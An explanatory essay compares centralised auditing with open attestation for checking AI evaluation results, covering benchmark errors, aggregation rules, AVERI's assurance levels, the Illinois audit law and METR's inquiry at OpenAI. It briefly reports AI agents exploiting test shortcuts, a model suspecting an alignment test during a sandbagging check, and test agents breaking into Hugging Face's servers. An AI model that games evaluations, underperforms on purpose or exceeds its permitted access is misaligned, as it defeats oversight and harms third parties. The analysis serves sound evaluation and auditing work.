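# Centralised auditing versus open attestation for verifying AI evaluation results

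## What an evaluation result claims and how outsiders could check it

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Most evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers run evaluations before they release a model and publish the scores in the documents that accompany it. Government institutes, non-profit groups and academics also run evaluations. Regulators, customers and researchers rely on the scores, though hardly any of them have seen the test or the model's answers.

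Those outsiders can learn a result in two ways. In centralised auditing, an auditor (an organisation independent of the developer) examines the system, often with confidential access, and reports a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) advocates a demanding version based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". In open attestation, many parties publish signed claims with evidence, and anyone may recompute, dispute or combine them. Hypercerts' *Working with evaluations* describes one such system, which is not specific to AI. Evaluators sign their assessments of a project, nobody can delete another evaluator's assessment, and users decide which evaluators to count and how much weight to give each.

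Evaluation results also differ in how much is published. A verdict is a published conclusion, such as a pass, a grade or a summary, without the data needed to recompute it. An evidence record is the published material behind a result, which can include some or all of the model's identity, the settings, the test items, the outputs and the scores. Auditors tend to publish verdicts, while open attestation needs evidence records. However, an auditor could also publish all of its evidence, and a developer could publish only the word "pass" with a valid cryptographic signature.

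A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. A digital signature shows which holder of a secret key signed a statement and that nobody has altered it since. The *digital signature* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, adds that the signer cannot later disown the statement. A signature does not show that the statement is true. A commitment is a hash that someone publishes before releasing a file, so that others can later confirm it is the same file. A transparency log is a public record that accepts new entries but does not let anyone change or remove old ones without being detected. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out an internet standard for logging signed statements. An earlier draft, IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2024), allows the signer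 to be an auditor or reviewer as well as the maker of the product.

### Five claims in one sentence

The sentence "model M scored 85% on benchmark B and is safe to release" contains at least five claims: that the system tested was model M, that the run took place as described, that each item received the right score, that the method of combining the item scores is defensible, and that the total implies something about whether the model is safe to release. Evidence for one of these claims is often no evidence for the next.

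A model's name doesn't show which version was tested, because developers update models without renaming them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, received two successive checkpoints, or saved versions, of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer checkpoint completed a simulated cyberattack called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before. A report on "Mythos Preview" could therefore be right about one checkpoint and wrong about the other. When a developer releases a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), publishing a hash of the weights is an easy fix, because anyone can then check that they have the same file.

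The problem is harder for most commercial models, because their interfaces return only text. A provider could substitute a cheaper model for some share of requests, and no single response would reveal the swap. *API-TAIL* (2026) offers a statistical test that looks for an excess of atypical responses across many requests. It detected a 10% substitution with a probability of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings, and its false-alarm rate stayed at or below 6.9% on all 26 honest services in the trial. The test provides good evidence but falls some way short of proof, mainly because honest providers also run the same model in different ways.

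At present, outsiders mostly have to take somebody's word that an evaluation run took place as described. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined the evaluation services of Amazon, OpenAI and Google and found that none of them signs its results cryptographically. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed common format for testing AI agents, says that its current release writes unsigned files, which anyone who handles them could edit, and that hashes and signatures are planned. Signatures would reveal such edits, but they would not stop a developer from signing the record of a run that never happened, or from running the test ten times and signing only the best result. To guard against fabrication, an outsider needs a witness, a second run, or hardware that attests to the software it ran, such as a secure enclave (a protected area of a computer whose memory the machine's operator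 cannot read). The useful evidence against selective reporting is a public entry that the tester makes before each run starts.

Scoring can introduce large errors, even though it looks mechanical. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark with 731 public tasks. Some tests required details missing from the instructions, and others were so thin that an incomplete fix would pass. OpenAI's automated pipeline identified 200 broken tasks and its human reviewers identified 249, and OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. By then, the best pass rate had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of faults, only 531 tasks were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 tasks that OpenAI counted as broken, which nobody could tell from the score alone.

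Many benchmarks use a second AI model as the grader, which introduces another kind of error. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 models as judges of safety and found that surface features, such as apologetic or wordy phrasing, could distort the judgement of which source was safer. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives the same warning about AI judges that count refusals. It recommends that evaluators disclose the judge's version and instructions and how far humans checked its work. An outsider checking the scoring therefore needs instance-level data (the prompt, output and score for each item) and either the scoring code or the judge's instructions.

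### How the combining rule can decide the result

Aggregation is the rule that turns many scores into one number or decision. Suppose a developer must show that its model refuses at least 80% of harmful requests, and three evaluators report refusal rates of 82, 90 and 61. The mean is 77.7 and the model fails. The median is 82 and it passes. Other reasonable rules split the same way:

| Rule | Combined result | Outcome at a threshold of 80 |
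|---|---|---|
| Mean of the three rates | 77.7 | Fail |
| Median of the three rates | 82 | Pass |
| Lowest rate | 61 | Fail |
| Majority of evaluators | 2 of 3 above 80 | Pass |
| All requests pooled, if the evaluators sent 500, 500 and 100 | 83.7 | Pass |

A reader who receives only the verdict cannot see that it depended on the choice of rule. A reader who has the three numbers can see this and ask why one evaluator got 61. If that evaluator used stronger attacks, the median discards the most informative of the three measurements. If that evaluator's AI judge mistook polite refusals for compliance, the model fails under the mean because of a grading error. Readers might be able to tell which happened from the prompts and outputs, but not from the three numbers alone.

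The example is invented, but published benchmarks show the same effect. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of AI legal consultation, takes the median of three AI judges' scores. When its developers recomputed 168,383 three-judge scores with the mean, more than half of those in the two categories that call for the most professional judgement changed by over 0.05. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compared eight submissions that appear on two benchmarks for speeding up software, GSO and SWE-fficiency. The two official rankings agreed weakly, with a correlation of 0.452, where 1 would mean an identical order. Rescoring the same SWE-fficiency outputs with a GSO-style rule raised the correlation to 0.762, so much of the disagreement about which agents were better came from how the scores were calculated.

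There is no neutral way to combine benchmark scores. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) cites Arrow's theorem, a 1950 result from voting theory, which implies that no aggregation method has every desirable property for all possible inputs. HELM, a widely used suite of benchmarks, at first ranked models by mean win rate (how often a model beats the others). In 2025 its HELM Capabilities leaderboard used the mean score instead, partly because a win rate depends on which other models are in the table. However, *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) found that a developer can shift a mean score by training hard on relatively few tasks, whereas shifting a win rate requires gains across much of the suite. The analysis assumes a developer who can push chosen tasks to a perfect score, so it measures exposure to cheating, not how much cheating occurs.

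An outsider can therefore reasonably demand the item scores, the rule, and some evidence that the rule came before the scores. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) outlines one way to provide that evidence. When a funding agency adopts its policy, it signs a list of hashes covering the approved model, marking scheme and prompt, and stores the list in a transparency log. The agency cannot later change the rules without leaving a trace.

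### From 85% to "safe to release"

The last claim in the sentence is the one people act on, but recomputation does the least to verify it, partly because of statistical uncertainty. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on similar questions runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival's score of 87% may not mean the rival is better. If the pass mark were 80%, a score of 83% would leave it unclear whether the model passes.

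Most of what an evaluation result claims depends on argument. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) traces how OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4o arrived at a "medium" rating for persuasion. Voice was rated low risk, and text crossed from low to medium only "marginally", but most readers remember just the overall label. The paper also separates tests run before a developer adds safeguards from tests run afterwards, since a reader who sees only the later figure may credit the model with safety that comes from the filters around it. To check the reasoning that leads from a score to a release decision, an outsider would need to know the threshold, when it was set, which safeguards were active during the test, and why the benchmark is thought to bear on the harm in question. Readers can still disagree about that reasoning even when all of this is published.

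### Why honest runs differ

Two competent, honest teams can report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark, even if neither makes a mistake. Every Eval Ever, a public repository of evaluation results, has made it possible to measure these disagreements. They arise mainly because current evaluations test more than the model. Older tests graded a model's reply to a question, while newer ones let the model work through many steps inside a harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and retry logic around it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) treats the harness as part of the result, because a model may finish a long task in a harness that saves its progress and retries failed actions but never finish it in a simpler one.

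An evaluation result also depends on the computing budget, which evaluators usually count in tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI cites an AISI test on simulated computer networks in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. The 59% is the largest gain, so the typical gain was presumably smaller. A report that gave only the 10-million-token figure would have been accurate, but it would have misled anyone who took it for the limit of what the model can do. OpenAI advises calling such a figure a lower bound.

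There seems to be no general way to correct a score for the model's token budget, because the effect of budget differs from one benchmark to another. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, rose by an average of 11.9 percentage points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling an already generous budget added 0.3 points, and on the medical benchmark HealthBench, a budget hundreds of times larger also added 0.3. Letting models resubmit answers on Humanity's Last Exam also raised scores, by 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and by 9.3 when it did not. A score is therefore hard to interpret without its token budget and its rule on attempts.

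Companies vary these settings between their own releases. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a LessWrong post, tracks how the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified was run for several model launches. Its author also wrote OpenAI's critique of the benchmark. Anthropic ran 489 of the benchmark's 500 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a planning tool, then all 500 for Claude 4 without the tool. It averaged results over 5 trials for Opus 4.5 and over 25 for Opus 4.6. OpenAI used a subset of 477 tasks. Readers routinely compare the resulting scores side by side.

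Sometimes, though, a low budget or a plain harness is the right choice. AISI caps one of its cyber test suites at 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time, even though it knows the cap understates what models can do. OpenAI says the right setup depends on the claim. Claims about what a model can do at its strongest need the best credible setup, comparisons between models need shared conditions, and claims about safeguards need the strongest attack that a realistic adversary could mount. Reports should state which kind of claim they are making, along with the system, harness, budget and checks for distortion. Such a check greatly changed a result from METR, a non-profit that estimates how long a task AI agents can handle. METR first estimated about 13 hours for GPT-5.4, but human reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and without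 those the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

OpenAI has an interest in this advice, since its own models are being tested and it asks evaluators to include a baseline run with Codex, its coding product. The advice is still sound, but its list of disclosures includes descriptions of the tasks and methods and omits the outputs and item scores. An evaluator could follow it fully and still publish a result that outsiders cannot recompute.

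### The case for auditors and the case for open evidence

Auditors can examine material that nobody should publish. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, which gives developers reason to guard the weights. Some test items are dangerous, such as detailed questions and answers about weapons. Publishing a test also spoils it, because later models may train on the questions. ISED concludes that only withholding a large proportion of the items substantially reduces that risk.

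Another argument for centralised auditing is expertise. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, its specialists built a custom harness and found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that got past the model's safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, checked whether the same model would underperform on purpose if high scores might block its release. The model answered correctly, which would seem reassuring if only the verdict were reported. But OpenAI reports that Apollo also reviewed the model's written reasoning and found signs in 52% of those samples that the model suspected an alignment test. Few outsiders have the access or the skill to do either kind of work.

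An auditor can also be held responsible. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, argues that companies may go easier on themselves than an external evaluator would, and points to the role of independent evaluation in other fields. But one commenter told NTIA that if auditors could face liability for false assurance, AI audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. The liability that keeps auditors careful may therefore also lead them to publish only a verdict. NTIA responds by insisting that auditors disclose their scope and method, which helps readers understand a verdict but doesn't let them recompute it.

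Open evidence addresses a different worry, that the auditor may be wrong or may depend too much on the company. Anyone, including people no developer would have chosen, can check an open record without first deciding whether to trust the people who produced it. The rescoring of GSO and SWE-fficiency needed no permission because both benchmarks release their outputs task by task. Open checking is also harder for a developer to capture than an auditor, who relies on the developer for access and perhaps for fees. Even *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, which proposes that third-party auditors run every benchmark in a model release, would bar AI companies from the auditors' boards and avoid dependence on any one funder. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) sorted hundreds of assessment methods by scope and independence and found that each trades access for credibility.

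Open attestation also keeps disagreement visible. In the three-evaluator example, the 61 stays on the record next to the 82 and the 90, and a reader who thinks the lowest figure should govern can apply that rule. An auditor would probably resolve the disagreement internally and report the outcome. But open evidence helps only when someone is willing to publish it, and little may be published about the most dangerous capabilities. ISED proposes giving the public enough detail to understand the findings, governments and other trusted bodies the sensitive material, and the developer the full findings, including vulnerabilities. The public would then still have to rely on someone else's verdict about the most dangerous capabilities.

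## AVERI's auditing framework and the laws that require audits

The most developed case for relying on auditors comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. Its founder, Miles Brundage, and 47 co-authors published *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026. "Frontier" here covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that an outside organisation with access to non-public information verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against the law, industry standards and the developer's own policies. Some of the co-authors work for groups that already test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have experience of auditing and an interest in more of it.

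### Why they think publication is not enough

The co-authors want developers to publish more but think publication alone would not let outsiders judge whether a frontier company is safe. Besides the usual concerns about confidentiality and expertise, they expect public information to become less useful. Companies may keep their riskiest systems for internal use, where outsiders can't test them, and may publish less about dangerous capabilities to avoid helping criminals. As systems grow more complex, a final answer reveals less about how the system produced it, and a capable model may deceive its testers or underperform on purpose.

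Their best argument is about what they call abstraction errors, which are conclusions that are right about the thing examined but wrong about the company. An evaluator may test the best-behaved model and miss a riskier one that only staff can use. A company may relax a filter or add a tool after the test. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Or the company may protect its model weights poorly even though its public interface is secure, so that a thief could run the model without the safeguards the evaluator tested.

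Open evidence does little to prevent these errors. Suppose a company publishes every prompt, output and score from a test of its public chatbot, so anyone can recompute the total. That record could be flawless even if the company's own engineers use a more capable model with the safeguards off. Recomputing the total wouldn't reveal this, but an auditor who could interview staff and see how the company uses its computers might discover it.

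Confidentiality and the need for expertise are strong reasons to keep evidence from outsiders when the claim is about a whole company. They don't seem to be good reasons when the claim is that a model scored 85% on a public benchmark, because the questions are already public and most of the answers are harmless.

Brundage and co-authors would leave most auditing to private organisations. They think governments struggle to hire and retain enough specialists and to keep up with the industry, and they worry about giving one institution too much power over AI. Governments would set minimum standards for auditors and punish negligent ones.

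### Four levels of assurance

Audits vary greatly in depth, so the co-authors define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each successive level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust. The co-authors stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months; several versions of a model through its API, the model's written reasoning, some company documents | Standard tests found no evidence of a given dangerous capability in this system | Any deliberate concealment; capabilities that take skill to bring out | $300,000 to $600,000 |
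| AAL-2 | Months; the ability to switch off safeguards, internal safety documents, interviews across the company | The company's own tests hold up when rerun, and it followed its release procedure | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years; model weights, training data, safety-related internal messages, authority to examine anything | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Collusion between several parties; tampering with the monitoring system or the hardware supply | Several million dollars a year |
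| AAL-4 | Continuous access; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

As of January 2026, the best audits had reached AAL-1. AVERI's paper includes METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first such audits. At this level, the auditor mostly accepts the company's statements without checking them, and the conclusion applies to one system for a short time.

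AAL-2 would do much more to show whether a published score is true. The auditor would rerun a sample of the company's internal evaluations and check for signs that it reported only favourable results. It would also develop a statistical signature of the model to check that customers get the model the auditor tested. These checks address three of the weak points in the claim "model M scored 85% on benchmark B": the model's identity, the conduct of the run, and selective reporting. The co-authors expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading companies, with AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI.

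Neither AAL-1 nor AAL-2 would reliably catch a company that set out to deceive its auditor. This is a serious limitation because the people who most need convincing are those who suspect AI companies of such deception. Only AAL-4 is meant to satisfy a reader who assumes bad faith. The co-authors thought it was infeasible at the time of writing, but that it might become feasible in late 2027 if heavy investment began soon. AAL-4 also relies on tools that advocates of open attestation favour, such as hardware attestation and tamper-evident logs. The auditors would use these tools for their own assurance, so the public would still have to trust the auditors.

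The public would see roughly the same kind of document at every assurance level. The company's board and senior executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. Everyone else would get a standard summary of the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions. The company could publish this summary itself, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. An AAL-4 summary should deserve far more confidence than an AAL-1 summary because more evidence supports its verdict, but readers could not recompute either one.

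The framework includes a form of recomputation, but only for insiders. A second auditor with the unredacted report and the same access should be able to repeat the key steps and reach similar conclusions, except where the first auditor used techniques of its own. The framework also suggests that an oversight body could inspect auditors by having a separate team redo an audit. This could catch many of the errors that outsiders catch in open records. But it would roughly double the cost of the audit, and only someone with authority could order it, not an outsider who doubts a result.

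Disagreements between the company and the auditor would also stay mostly private. The company could correct factual errors in a draft and respond to the preliminary findings. The auditor would record its objections and, where appropriate, include them in the final report. If they still disagreed, an arbitrator could decide. When a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it withheld, as financial auditors do. The framework doesn't describe a way for outsiders to challenge a conclusion.

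Auditors with deep access could leak trade secrets or have them stolen. The co-authors suggest that auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, and METR's inquiry at OpenAI is a recent example of evaluators working inside a company. They also suggest secure computing environments in which the auditor can test the model without copying it and the company can't see the test. AVERI has since piloted this idea with a secure enclave.

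An audit's conclusions go out of date as the company changes its systems. The co-authors therefore want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changes materially. They concede that nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count as material. Until there is an agreed threshold, readers will have trouble knowing whether a six-month-old audit still applies to a model that its developer updates every few weeks.

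### Who pays the auditor

In most industries, the company under audit chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts this arrangement for now but treats it as a danger. Payment should not depend on the findings, but that rule isn't enough, because an auditor may still expect to lose the next contract or access to the next model if its report is harsh. The paper recommends standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay. For the lower levels, the paper calls for urgent research into other ways of paying, with progress by the end of 2026.

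Their warning comes from financial auditing. Enron, an American energy company, and Wirecard, a German payments company, both collapsed after their auditors had approved false accounts. The co-authors conclude that auditors become unreliable when most of their income comes from a few large clients. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors, and the co-authors want a similar body for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They say financial auditing still has conflicts of interest even with that board. The public also tends to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, which is much more than auditors promise.

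Auditors may depend more on individual clients in frontier AI than in ordinary accounting, because there are so few companies to audit. In other fields, a client usually threatens an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. An auditor whose only clients were six frontier companies, each paying the same amount, would get about 17% of its fees from each. The co-authors recognise this and suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, but that would weaken the safeguard where the financial precedent suggests it matters most. Auditors could avoid the problem by taking on many smaller clients or other kinds of work.

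AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts API credits, which pay for the use of their models. Credits are a weaker inducement than cash because they can't pay salaries or rent, but they still leave AVERI somewhat dependent on the companies. Testing a model thoroughly can take a great many tokens, so a company could make a critical evaluator's work more expensive by stopping the credits.

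Auditors have far less money than the companies they examine, so the threat of a lawsuit over an unfavourable report might lead them to refuse the riskiest systems, which most need an independent check. The co-authors propose limited legal protection for auditors who follow established good practice, but warn against making it so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable when something goes wrong.

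### What Illinois will require

Illinois now requires part of this programme by law. It is the third US state, after California and New York, to impose safety and transparency duties on large AI developers, and the first to require an outside audit, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The California and New York laws rely mostly on developers' own disclosures, according to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

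The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires some developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting January 1, 2028. The requirement covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue would therefore be exempt, however capable its models. A developer that meets both criteria later has 90 days to comply.

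The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with one section of the Act, which requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. However, each developer sets its own thresholds for deciding when a model is dangerous, so an auditor could truthfully report full compliance by a company with lax thresholds or poor tests, provided it followed its framework. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that AI regulation generally has the same weakness, because existing rules mostly require companies to have a safety policy and contain few standards for what the policy should achieve.

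The same section of the Act forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who read this strictly would have to ask whether a company's published test results were true. This could be the Act's most useful clause for people who rely on evaluation results. But the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and it doesn't require the auditor to rerun any tests. Much will therefore depend on how the first auditors interpret their job.

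Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish two documents on its website: a "high-level summary" of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The Act does not specify what the summary must contain or who must write it. It does specify the contents of the report:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations
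- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls
- the people involved in the audit
- their conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The signature may be more useful than it looks, since *Frontier AI Auditing* cites evidence that financial auditing produces better results when lead auditors have to sign. But the list includes no test items, model outputs or scores. Separate rules for developers releasing a model also require only summaries of their risk assessments and the results. These summaries must be in a machine-readable format meant to help others verify claims about the model.

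Readers will be able to check the summary against the redacted report, which must appear beside it. Illinois goes further here than AVERI's framework, which would let a company publish only a summary and the auditor's statement that it is fair. Checking whether the report itself is right will be much harder. The developer may remove whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The state may not see much more than the public does, because the Act entitles the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency to the report "with redactions". If either obtains an unredacted copy or the auditor's working papers, those documents are exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

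The Act protects the auditor's independence only lightly. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay for the work, but not on terms that depend on the result. Neither may hold a financial interest in the other. The Act does not limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, and it sets no waiting period for staff who move between auditor and developer. The auditor gets access to everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions make sense for model weights, but if applied widely, they would make it hard for an auditor to keep the records a second auditor would need to repeat the work.

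Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The maximum first penalty is about the cost of an AAL-2 audit, so a company would save little money by complying the first time. Large companies will probably comply anyway, since a public violation would embarrass them with customers and regulators, but they will have less reason to pay for a deep audit when a shallow one also satisfies the law.

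### Other states and the White House accord

California and Virginia have started by considering who should be allowed to audit. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 account by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, describes two California measures. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or performing AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how the state might license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

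These laws fill a gap in the Illinois Act, which requires "demonstrated competence" but sets up no body to judge it. The Illinois Act in turn fills a gap in these laws, since a register of qualified auditors achieves little unless companies have to hire them. A developer might eventually have to commission an audit under Illinois law and find the best-placed auditors on California's register. Nothing in either state's approach prevents this, although neither state planned a joint system.

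At the federal level the commitments are voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on September 29, 2026, on what the White House calls "Super Intelligence". The signatories include Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, which adds that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. For now they are only "morally binding", a phrase quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". The accord has four layers: safety controls, internal monitoring of those controls, independent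 audits, and oversight by the company's board.

Avani Desai points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord asks for outside assessments but does not define who is qualified to do them, what makes an assessor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could keep the promise with a thorough audit and another with a favourable report on a narrow question. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from rules that required accreditation. The criticism still seems right, and the Illinois Act shows that legislators can write at least basic rules on money and competence.

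Desai gives the example of a firm that helps a developer design its safety controls and later audits them, so that it is partly auditing its own work. The Illinois ban on financial interests might not cover this either, because a past consulting fee is not obviously a stake in the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* would require auditors to keep audits strictly separate from consulting.

Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own rules, but only if it requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's own. A voluntary accord would hardly meet that condition. If the federal government made the accord binding without defining independence, Illinois officials would have a good argument that it still did not meet the condition.

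### What audits can miss and what reports leave out

Legally required audits may not examine the right things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the main sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

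AVERI proposes auditing the whole company and letting auditors widen their inquiry when they find something worrying. That would help, but the Illinois Act doesn't give auditors this freedom. They report on compliance with one section of one law, which deals only with catastrophic risk. A chatbot that encouraged self-harm among its users would fall within AVERI's proposed scope but probably outside the Illinois audit. The narrower duty has some merit because auditors can apply it consistently and courts can enforce it, whereas an instruction to look into anything worrying would be hard to enforce.

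Another objection is that evaluation reports often omit important context. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined existing reports and found that most left out details such as the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access to the model they had. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether "we found no problems" came from a thorough search or a brief one. The paper proposes a standard card that covers who the auditor is, the scope, the methods, the access, the integrity of the process and any review of the work. The Illinois Act requires several of these items, including the people, the conflicts and the methods. AVERI's assurance levels serve a similar purpose, because an informed reader can tell from "AAL-1" that the auditor relied heavily on the company's word.

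Better context makes a verdict easier to interpret but doesn't let anyone test it. A position paper from May 2026 is stricter, arguing that people should narrow safety claims that others cannot reproduce. Applied to an AAL-1 audit, this rule might turn "the model is safe" into "three weeks of testing through the API found no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks". *Frontier AI Auditing* gives a very similar sample conclusion for AAL-1, so the two sides may not disagree much on wording.

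They disagree more about who has to be able to reproduce a claim. If the public must be able to, nobody could make a firm claim about whether a model can help build a biological weapon, because nobody should publish the test. If a second auditor with the same access is enough, firm claims are possible, but outsiders must trust two auditors instead of one. The second option seems better for dangerous capabilities, provided the second auditor is independent and reruns the tests. A claim that only one organisation has checked should probably be worded as cautiously as the position paper suggests.

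### Outside auditors for ordinary benchmarks

Most of the scores that people quote have nothing to do with weapons. For these, the LessWrong proposal offers a cheaper kind of audit, in which third parties run every benchmark in a model release, using one published method for all developers. The developer would give the auditor API access to the model at least a week before release and say which benchmarks it wanted. The auditor would promise in advance to publish the results on launch day. If a developer thought its model needed a particular harness, the auditor could test the model with and without it and publish both scores.

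The precedent is Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Manufacturers take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. The industry first attacked the tests as too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Euro NCAP has since tightened its tests many times, and it warns that ratings from different periods are not comparable. AI developers often change their settings between releases without such a warning. Large customers could push developers to take part by refusing to buy models that no third party has tested. Until auditors exist for this work, the proposal asks developers to agree on shared methods and publish a joint report on current and older models.

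This would make different developers' scores comparable and make it harder for a developer to report only its best run. Developers would still choose the benchmarks, so they could leave out the ones on which their models do badly. Requiring every developer to use the same list of benchmarks would prevent this. The auditor would also need to confirm that the developer released the same model it had submitted, which the proposal describes as difficult. A statistical check on the public service after launch would help confirm this.

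If every audit used the same method, any mistake in that method would also affect every score. If an independent auditor had run SWE-Bench Pro before anyone noticed the broken tasks, it would have published scores with the same errors for every model. The proposal calls for auditors to publish results but does not cover model outputs. There is little reason to withhold outputs for a public benchmark. The auditor would already have the files, and if it released them with the scoring code, outsiders could look for errors it had missed.

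## METR's inquiry at OpenAI and its public time-horizon data

METR has published some results as an auditor with confidential access and others as open data. In August 2026 it reported on an inquiry inside OpenAI that relied on records the public cannot see. It publishes the scores and code for its best-known measurement, the time horizon, and several outsiders have reworked them. Because the same organisation did both, any difference in what readers can check comes from what METR was free to publish, not from its competence or reputation.

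### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI brought in METR to study how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported the results on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety group, and joined the investigation under contract.

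The three planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six there. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a second, overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts. In all, they reviewed roughly 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They say the return visits led them to revise the report significantly, so a report written after the first two days would have carried the same names but given a poorer account.

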